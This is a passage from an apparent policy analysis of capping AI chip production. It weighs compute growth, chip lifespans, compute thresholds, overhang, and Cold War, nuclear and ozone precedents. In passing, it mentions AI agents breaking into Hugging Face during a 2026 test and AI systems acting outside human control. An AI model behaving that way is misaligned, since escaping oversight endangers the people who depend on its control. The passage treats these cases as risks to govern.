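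The review places AI among the harder cases because the term covers many activities with different risks, and a rule aimed at all of them can easily restrict the wrong ones. Chip production looks more like nuclear power, since both have a few plants run by competent operators. But unlike a reactor, a chip is dangerous only when somebody runs a dangerous system on it. There is also much less agreement that AI chips need strict control than that reactors do.

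### What a year's delay costs

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put one year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

If the world's whole stock of AI computing power grows at that rate, about 62% of it is less than a year old, and 85% is less than two years old. If states stopped production a year from now instead of today, they would have 2.6 times as much computing power to deal with.

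Existing chips would remain after a halt in production. Epoch estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) that more than 15 million H100-equivalents had been sold.

If 20% of chips break down or are retired each year, 80% remain after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three, so about half are gone in three years. At that rate, the extra stock from a one-year delay would take more than four years to disappear.

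Nobody knows how long AI chips really last. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, critics put a chip's realistic life at two or three years, while Nvidia puts it at four to six. The report also cites a Meta study in which 9% of chips failed per year. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), quotes an unnamed Google architect who thinks heavily used chips survive for one to two years, or three at most.

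Anecdotal evidence also suggests longer chip lives. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full use. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

Part of this dispute is about money rather than breakdowns. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so a company with limited electricity may replace an old chip that still works. A halt in production would remove that reason because there would be no newer chips to buy. Owners would probably keep their chips in service longer than they do now and take more trouble to repair them. If 9% failed each year and nobody retired the rest, more than half would still be working after seven years.

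The age of the stock also matters. The last column below assumes that every chip works for exactly five years and that the stock grew 2.6-fold a year before the halt. Most of the chips are therefore new, so few wear out at first.

| Years after the halt | 20% lost each year | 9% lost each year | Every chip lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 75% | 86% |
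| 4 | 41% | 69% | 62% |
| 5 | 33% | 62% | 0% |

The time it takes to build a fab is another reason to act early. Chipmakers are already deciding how much capacity they will have around 2030, and states that wait for clear evidence of danger may have to stop half-built plants that investors and workers depend on. Collingridge described how such commitments can reinforce themselves. Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built more supply. Consumers then used more energy, which seemed to prove the planners right, and the same could happen with data centres.

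*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares early AI regulation with border closures in a pandemic. Closures work best before the disease has spread, when governments know least about it, so the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a government that closes its borders usually knows that the disease exists and is harmful. Supporters of a chip limit have to persuade people mostly with forecasts, although the incidents of 2026 have made those forecasts easier to believe.

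Governments that start late could still inspect data centres and restrict what owners do with their chips. But that is more intrusive than slowing the production of new chips, and it becomes harder as the number of chips grows.

### Who would go without chips?

People can use the same chip to train a more dangerous model, search for new medicines or test whether a model is deceiving researchers. A cap on production would make chips scarcer for all three uses.

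If governments capped chip production and left allocation to the market, the chips would go to the highest bidders, and the leading AI companies have more money than hospitals or universities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of computing power is still outside the top labs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

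A lab that uses 5% of a fixed stock of chips could quadruple its computing power by outbidding other users until it held 20%. A production cap might therefore do little at first to slow the projects that most worry its supporters, while taking chips away from less profitable work. Epoch expects the top labs to use a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more on new production, so a cap would affect them sooner.

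Governments could reserve some chips for safety research and public services, but they would have to decide what counts as safety research. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models how governments could pay private regulators to improve AI safety, notes that experts disagree about whether safety work is separate from capability work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

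*Both eyes open* also warns that deterring more unsafe behaviour often means slowing companies down when the risks are low. Han and colleagues likewise found that restraint can do harm. This harm is hard to avoid with a production cap, because the chips are made long before anyone knows what they will be used for. Licensing buyers would let regulators draw finer distinctions, but they would need to know much more about what each buyer was doing.

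### How much compute is too much?

Setting a cap also means choosing a number, and nobody can show that making 5 million AI chips a year is safe while making 10 million is not. Researchers have debated a similar problem with compute thresholds, which apply rules to any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework set one at 10^26.

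In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker objects that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She calls fixed thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports. There are at least three ways in which a model can be more dangerous than its training compute suggests:

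1. Its developer can use more compute when running it. Many models give better answers if they work on each question for longer.
2. The developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability for far less compute.
3. The developer can train an existing model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. This typically takes less than 1% of the compute that the original training needed.

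The first of these has already caused problems. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in steps, even though they were among the most capable models available. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using extra compute when a model is run could make the whole approach fail. It adds that this has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute.

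A threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators might not have enough staff to examine them all, and some developers would be small firms with little capacity to comply.

Governments could keep the threshold limited to the few most advanced models by raising it as developers use more compute. But they would have to lower it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute.

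Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe thresholds as one tool among many, which regulators could combine with tests of what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats them as an imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention, and notes that influential Chinese scholars have also recommended them. Regulators can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but they can't estimate its abilities that early.

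That is a good defence of a threshold that triggers further checks. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer only has to run some tests and file reports. The defence is much weaker for a threshold that bans training, or for a cap on chips, because no later test corrects the mistake. Supporters of such limits need a better reason for the exact number than supporters of a reporting rule do.

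A production cap avoids one of the problems. Running a model takes chips, just as training does, so a cap limits the extra compute developers can use to generate answers. But distillation and fine-tuning need so few chips that no plausible cap would prevent them.

Perhaps the most defensible cap would limit how fast computing power grows, since governments could set it without claiming that any particular total is safe. They could choose a rate slow enough for researchers to test each generation of models before the next one arrives. Governments would still have to guess how long the tests take, but they could correct that guess as they learned more.

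### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society for harm instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of people's hands. They call the first approach resilience and the second non-proliferation, in which they include export controls on hardware and licences for building AI models.

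Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, so estimates of the danger are personal judgements that differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

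They also think restrictions could make other dangers worse. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, those companies gain power over everyone else, and a failure at one of them affects more people. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

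Resilience means strengthening many defences. Against cyberattacks, governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids find and repair weaknesses, using AI tools where these help. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not the next attack involved AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people dealt with the first internet worms by improving software and fixing flaws faster, not by restricting access to computers.

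Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can always keep up, because biological weapons seem to them much easier to build than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that defenders can intervene at each of these points. Both arguments seem partly right. Screening DNA orders is cheap and sensible, but a single failure could cause very large damage, and screening does nothing about an AI system that acts outside human control.

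On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this, because it happened during a test.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives a different reply. It says that AI could differ from every earlier technology even if its effects are gradual at first. Yet it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, because with such a powerful technology, a country can't safely slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. This argument is stronger against one country holding back alone than against a limit that binds every country, although neither would restrain criminals and terrorists.

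Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium is hard to accept for the most advanced training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips. Nearly all of the best chips depend on EUV machines from ASML. The claim is much stronger for abilities that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, and nobody needs a new fab to run them. But the developers of those models also train on large numbers of chips, so a shared limit on production would probably slow them too.

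Their criticism of non-proliferation applies only partly to such a limit, because it would restrict the leading countries too, rather than reserve powerful AI for a chosen few. The limit could still concentrate power if the richest companies bought most of the remaining chips, which is a good reason to combine it with rules about who gets them.

The two sides could agree on some preparation. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt AI work before they decide whether to use it. They argue that this ability would be useful even to people who doubt that AI will escape human control, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early warning systems, more transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government. Some of the same inspectors and records could serve both proposals. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry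 that emergency powers tend to grow, and they ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, which is also fair to ask of those who support a chip limit.

### How better methods wear a limit down

Even a perfectly enforced cap would lose its effect over time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less compute. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to weaken many forms of compute regulation.

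Suppose a dangerous capability needs ten times as much compute as the largest project has. If the project gets no more chips but its methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years its chips can do the work of g^t times as many. It reaches the capability when g^t = 10, which gives

t = log 10 / log g

This takes about 2.1 years at a threefold gain per year, 1.3 years at sixfold, and 0.6 years at sixtyfold. A capability that needs a hundred times as much compute takes twice as long.

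The next table shows what a limit on chips achieves by comparing these times with those in two other cases. In the first, the project's hardware keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. In the second, the project loses 20% of its hardware a year because nobody can replace broken chips.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Hardware grows 2.6-fold a year | Hardware stays the same | Hardware shrinks by 20% a year |
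|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 6-fold | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |

If methods improve threefold a year, freezing the hardware delays the capability by about a year. At sixfold the delay is a little over five months, and at sixtyfold it is five or six weeks. The value of a chip limit therefore depends heavily on how fast methods improve, and researchers disagree about that rate.

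Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate in their draft agreement. Ball puts the improvement at about 400% a year, which could mean fourfold or fivefold. He adds that hardware also gets cheaper, so that a given capability costs about a tenth as much after a year. A production limit would largely end the savings from cheaper hardware, since scarce chips would be more likely to rise in price than to fall.

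Estimates of how quickly AI models become more compute-efficient differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some compare how much compute an old and a new model need to predict text equally well, while others compare how much they need to get the same score on tests of maths, programming or general knowledge. Using test scores can give a much higher rate, because developers can choose training data that suits the tests or train on a stronger model's answers. Neither practice necessarily helps to create an ability that no model has yet.

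The size of an efficiency gain also depends on whether inference is counted. Suppose a new model takes a tenth of the training compute of an old one but uses ten times as much compute for each answer. The gain is tenfold if only training is counted, but the new model may be no improvement for a developer that has to answer millions of questions with a fixed number of chips.

The compute needed for a given ability seems unlikely to keep falling sixtyfold a year. Over two years it would fall by a factor of 3,600, so a model that took 10^26 FLOP would need only about 3 × 10^22. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed could train that in about seven weeks. Such a rate is more plausible for a short period when many developers are copying something that one of them has already done. If it did continue, no limit on chip production could work for long.

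A limit could also change the rate. Fewer chips would slow progress, because researchers test new methods by training models and some improvements may show their value only in very large training runs. But scarce chips would also give every developer a stronger reason to save compute. The first effect seems likely to be larger if the limit is strict, but there is no good evidence on how much larger.

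Governments can't keep up with efficiency gains just by tightening a production cap. If efficiency triples each year, the total compute available would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the most powerful system at the same level. Even a complete halt in production would reduce the total by only about 20% in the earlier example. Governments would also have to restrict research or remove working chips from use. Without those steps, a production limit delays dangerous systems but doesn't prevent them, and its value depends on whether people use the delay to make AI safer.

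### What happens when the limit ends

Critics of an AI pause often worry about overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because people would have less time to notice problems in one generation of systems before a much more capable one appeared.

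How much capacity builds up during a restriction depends on what it covers. If states forbade large training runs for three years but allowed chip production to continue, and computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 18 times as large when the pause ended. If methods also improved threefold a year, each unit of computing power would achieve 27 times as much. As soon as the pause ended, developers could do about 475 times as much as before it began.

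During a halt in chip production, by contrast, developers can keep training on the chips they have, so they use each better method as they find it. They still make progress, but they don't build up a hidden reserve of chips.

| Policy, kept up for three years | Gain in effective computing power | When developers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs paused, chips accumulate | About 475-fold | All at once, when the pause ends |
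| Production stopped, training continues | 14-fold to 27-fold | Gradually, during the halt |
| Large training runs paused and production stopped | 14-fold to 27-fold | All at once, when the pause ends |

The lower figure, 14-fold, applies if 20% of chips go out of use each year, and the higher one applies if none do. The 475-fold jump is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train large models, although they would still want many to run existing ones. Researchers would also find it harder to improve their methods without large experiments. But even a tenth of that jump would be larger than the one in the bottom row.

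When a production halt ends, the fabs have to make new chips before anyone can use them. Suppose the stock has fallen to 51% of its original size and the fabs immediately return to their old output, which at the earlier growth rate was about 62% of the original stock per year. Computing power would then roughly double in the first year. After a pause in training alone, developers would have 18 times as much on the first day.

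This advantage disappears if companies build new fabs during the halt and leave them idle. Idle fabs are also a form of overhang, though a slower one than idle chips because they would still have to make the chips after the halt ends. A production limit would therefore need to cover new fabs and chipmaking machines as well as finished chips.

States could loosen either policy gradually, by raising the production cap or the permitted size of training runs a little each year. If they had only paused training, loosening the pause gradually would take a lot of discipline, because every developer would already own the chips for a much larger run and would suspect its rivals of preparing one. If states had also capped chip production when the pause began, developers would have far less to gain from breaking the agreement.

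## What do earlier controls on computers, nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals show?

States have never capped the production of computer chips, so the best evidence on how a cap would work comes from older controls. Western controls on computers during the Cold War covered the same technology, but they restricted exports rather than setting limits that all sides shared. The agreements on nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals included rival states, and the ozone agreement capped production for all its members.

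### Selling computers to the other side

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work on 1 January 1950. The United States and its allies used it to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without everyone's consent. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), CoCom had no treaty behind it and could not punish members that broke the rules. In the early years, American aid gave members a reason to comply. Western Europe received $6.3 billion of it in 1949, when its total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion.

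A company that wanted to sell a listed item asked its government to seek an exception, and a single member's objection could stop the sale. Members refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The low refusal rate is poor evidence of how strict the controls were, because problematic cases often did not reach the committee.

A strict embargo covered computers until 1971. The historian Mario Daniels describes what replaced it in *Safeguarding Détente*, a 2022 article that the German exchange service DAAD (2024) reprinted. In November 1970, the US government vetoed a proposed sale of two computers by the British company ICL to a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, because Soviet scientists might use them for nuclear weapons work. Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed to President Nixon, who approved the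 sale in May 1971 on condition that Britain enforce safeguards after delivery. In March 1974, a secret US directive made this arrangement general policy. It also raised the speed threshold for special scrutiny of sales from 8 million to 32 million bits a second.

The safeguards resemble those now proposed for AI chips:

1. Western specialists could enter the computer room, and for the largest machines they reported every month.
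2. The computer recorded its calculations, and US intelligence analysts studied the records.
3. If a machine was more powerful than its stated purpose required, the supplier had to scale it down.
4. The buyer could keep only a small stock of spare parts, so the machine would eventually break down if deliveries stopped.
5. In exceptional cases, the supplier's engineers lived on site for years.

The suppliers paid for these controls, and a British delegate to CoCom calculated that ten years of quarterly inspections would cost more than the profit on a sale.

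The Soviet Union accepted these inspections 15 years before it let foreign nuclear inspectors onto its territory. Daniels argues that it did so because it needed computers its own engineers couldn't build, and accepting inspectors was a condition of getting them. The largest Soviet computer, the BESM-6, handled 13 million bits a second, while the IBM machine for the Kama truck factory handled 44 million.

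The arrangement failed when a company proposed selling a much faster machine. In 1975 the American firm Control Data applied to sell Moscow's weather centre a Cyber 76, which handled 723.5 million bits a second. It offered to station two employees there, run the machine on unique operating software that only they would hold, and monitor its use live from the United States. The US government refused after a review of almost two years. One worry was that Soviet users would slip in military calculations lasting as little as a tenth of a second. 1% of the Cyber 76's capacity was more than half that of a Soviet BESM-6. Inspectors of AI data centres would have the same difficulty, because hidden use of a small share of capacity becomes more valuable as chips improve.

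In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard from 1982 to 1984. The machines could shape large submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Both companies described the equipment in their export papers as simpler models that the rules allowed. A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985, but the affair became public only in 1987. The US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies in 1988.

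American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter, although the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived. Either way, a handful of machines gave the shipyard a lasting ability to make better propellers. This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. It would be harder to get away with falsely describing an EUV machine, because ASML has to install it.

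Smugglers also got computers past Cold War export controls. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* lists mainframes and supercomputers that they took to the Eastern bloc, and notes that the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members that controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

### When ordinary chips caught up

CoCom raised its limits as computers improved. In 1984 it raised the ceiling by half, to 48 million bits a second, and lifted controls on most personal computers, including the Apple II, as *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* reported. Shortly before German unification in 1990, it began to consider licences for machines of up to 1,000 million bits a second, according to Tech Monitor.

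CoCom closed in 1994. The United States kept its own limits, which it measured in millions of theoretical operations a second, or MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how they rose:

| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military buyers |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300, or 6,500 for military buyers |
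| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onwards apply to countries such as Russia and China. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which made it at least 30 times as powerful as the "high performance" computer of 1992.

Supercomputers were once easy to track because there were so few. *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists written soon after the Cold War, counts just over 300 main-line computers from Cray, a leading American maker. But companies were selling about 500,000 workstations a year, and buyers could link these or build powerful machines from mass-produced processors that fitted in a suitcase. The paper recommends relaxing controls on most technologies once sales reach 100,000 units.

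AI chips passed that mark long ago, but a production regime would count them at a few fabs instead of tracking them through thousands of shops. The more serious parallel is that ordinary processors may one day do what AI chips do now. The limits on chip research in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would slow this, but a cap on output alone would not.

US auditors doubted that the government had to loosen its limits on computer exports as fast as it did. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked good evidence that the machines had become uncontrollable. Testimony drawn from that work, also titled *Export Controls*, concluded that countries such as Russia and China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers. GAO could not assess the 1999 increase because the government had never defined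 "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The auditors had a point about 1998, but desktop computers passed the 2,000 MTOPS limit within a few years anyway, so stricter rules could have delayed access only a little.

Checks after delivery had also become weaker. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre by evading US licensing, and agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations. China did not let US officials check delivered computers until 1998, and by January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections. In the 1970s, engineers could monitor a few machines by living beside them, but nobody could monitor thousands that way.

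The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with Russia as a member. Its members share lists of arms and dual-use goods and tell one another about refused licences within 60 days. But each government makes its own licensing decisions and may approve a sale that another has just refused. The United States acted outside Wassenaar when it restricted chip sales to China in October 2022.

### Did the embargo hold back Soviet computing?

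Soviet computing fell behind the West's. When the US government blocked the sale of an advanced computer, Time reported that Western experts put the gap at three to ten years and saw no sign that it was closing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* predicted that the Soviets would not have a supercomputer before 1985, although an American company had delivered the first commercial one in 1976. By the early 1990s, Russian factories still couldn't reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, according to Goodman and colleagues, while Western factories made chips with over a million.

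It is much less clear how much of this the embargo caused. Soviet designers could not use Western components, which must have held them back. But Goodman and colleagues name cumbersome political and economic structures and a weak technology base as two of the biggest obstacles. In 1970 the Soviet Union made about 800 computers and the United States 16,000, and a ban on buying finished Western machines does not explain why Soviet factories built so few.

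Soviet planners also chose to copy Western computers. Their best-known project, Ryad, reproduced the IBM 360, and a country that copies a machine after its release will always be some years behind. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, also describes the Soviet Union buying and stealing computer technology instead of creating it. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that Western controls and Soviet policy shaped each other and that both widened the technology gap. Cappiello's account seems the most plausible, because the embargo did the most damage where the Soviet system was already weak.

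The lag did not end the arms race. The Russian contributors to the paper by Goodman and colleagues thought that better models and algorithms had largely made up for poor hardware in the most important projects. An embargo can apparently leave a rival a decade behind in computing without preventing the military work it was meant to stop.

### Nuclear material

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. States that cheated would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

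The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the Baruch Plan's controls took effect, and would not give up its veto. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan in December 1946, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union was well behind, and the plan would have ended its programme while American scientists kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts the same problem for an AI moratorium, because the country that is behind gains most from continuing.

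American officials had less reason to compromise because they expected their lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium ore, and the United States and Britain had been quietly buying up the known supplies. But Soviet geologists found ore in Central Asia, mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied more, and spies passed on American designs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Groves's mistake is a good reason to be wary of forecasts that China will need until the late 2030s to replace ASML's best machines.

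The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, set a more modest goal. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire them, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate on disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each operator's accounts against their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

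The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1% could hide enough for ten bombs. Chips would be easier to count, but counting declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had visited for years. The IAEA's accounts covered only what Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger inspection rights, but each state can choose whether to accept them.

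President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend countries that might otherwise have built their own weapons probably both helped keep the number down.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to slow the race between the two superpowers, although both were members. The world had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, which would be the closest nuclear equivalent of a cap on AI chips. Negotiators have never agreed on such a treaty. Pakistan objects that a freeze would leave India with a larger stock of the material.

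India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for nuclear sales. The group could not stop Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, for which the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and bought parts from European companies. The group did not agree on a list of controlled "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, until 1992, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

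### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Within a few years, the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned most CFC spray cans, although nobody had yet measured the loss of ozone. World production fell at first, but the bans covered only one use, and by the mid-1980s production was rising again as companies found other uses for the chemicals.

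British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. For industrialised countries, the protocol froze CFCs at their 1986 level from mid-1989, with a cut of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Each country had to limit both its production and its consumption, defined as

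consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 would therefore consume 80. Chips would also need both limits, because Taiwan makes many of the chips that American companies use, and a cap on production alone would not determine who gets them.

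The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked cutting back almost alone. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stop selling to them. Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. States with CFC plants already under construction could finish some of them, a concession the Soviet Union had sought. Chip-making countries with half-built fabs would probably ask for something similar.

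Governments then tightened the limits as the evidence improved. In 1992 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 1996, earlier than planned. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone without a new treaty, whereas the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets either China or the United States block any change.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own figures and scientists measure the gases in the air, but there are no international inspectors. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Every country now belongs to the protocol, CFC production has almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most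 of the world to recover by about 2040.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it limited | Producers | Danger shown first? | Rivals inside? | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Sales to communist states | Few for supercomputers, many for small machines | Soviet military threat, yes; harm from computers, no | No | National licences, some on-site inspections | Soviet lag, partly for other reasons |
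| Wassenaar, since 1996 | Members' sales of arms and dual-use goods | Many | Yes, for weapons | Russia yes, China no | Members report to each other | Loose coordination, no veto |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium, thorium and nuclear plants | Few known sources of rich ore | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Planned | International ownership and inspection | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | Few plants able to make bomb material | Yes | Yes, but on unequal terms | IAEA inspections | Nine nuclear-armed states, superpower race continued |
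| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Nuclear and dual-use exports | 6–59 for each dual-use item, by Belfield's count | Yes | Yes | National licences | Slower spread, with leaks |
| Montreal Protocol, since 1989 | Production and consumption of CFCs and similar chemicals | A few dozen companies | Ozone loss yes, its cause not fully | Yes | National reports, air measurements | Production almost ended |

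### What carries over to chips

The Montreal Protocol is the best model for the design of a chip cap. It began with a freeze near the output of the time, held rivals to the same limits, kept countries outside the treaty from profiting and could be revised. But it had advantages that a chip cap would lack. Large producers such as the American company DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more refrigerant. AI companies have no substitute for computing power, and their governments may see more of it as a source of military strength.

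Chipmakers might resist a cap less than expected, because it would raise the price of the chips they could still sell. The US government taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to capture the extra profits that scarcity would bring. Buyers would lose more, especially AI developers that need ever more chips.

A trade ban would also have less effect on a country that can supply itself. Refrigerator makers in countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost foreign customers as well as chemical supplies, but a secret AI project needs no foreign customers, and China already makes chips. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union accepted inspectors to get computers. A similar bargain would appeal more to a country without a chip industry than to China.

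Cheating with chips would also be harder to detect, because air sampling can't reveal a hidden fab or a stockpile of chips made before the agreement.

In none of these cases did countries agree to cap a valuable commercial input before anyone had seen the danger. The Baruch Plan came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and it still failed. States have banned a few weapons in advance, such as nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and blinding lasers in 1995, but those bans took no profitable product off the market. The early bans on CFC spray cans came closest, but only a few countries adopted them.

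Supporters of a chip cap can't point to an earlier success of the same kind. That doesn't prove that early limits fail, because governments have rarely tried them. Scher and colleagues themselves write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, and their case depends on superintelligence being an exception.

The danger from CFCs was a theory in 1974, but in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. The AI incidents of 2026 have moved the evidence for controlling chips part of the way from the first situation towards the second. But the ozone hole came back every year and any government could have it measured, whereas people still disagree about whether a break-in by test agents is a sign of catastrophe to come. Even with evidence of the hole, more than three and a half years passed between the scientists' report and the Montreal Protocol taking effect.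 At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's AI computing power would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

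## Have the chip controls since 2022 slowed the race or sharpened it?

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking machines since October 2022. These export controls bind only one side, unlike an international production limit, but such a limit would depend on the same few suppliers. After four years, the controls also provide some evidence of how buyers, allies and a determined rival respond when a government cuts off the supply.

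### From the first rules to rented chips

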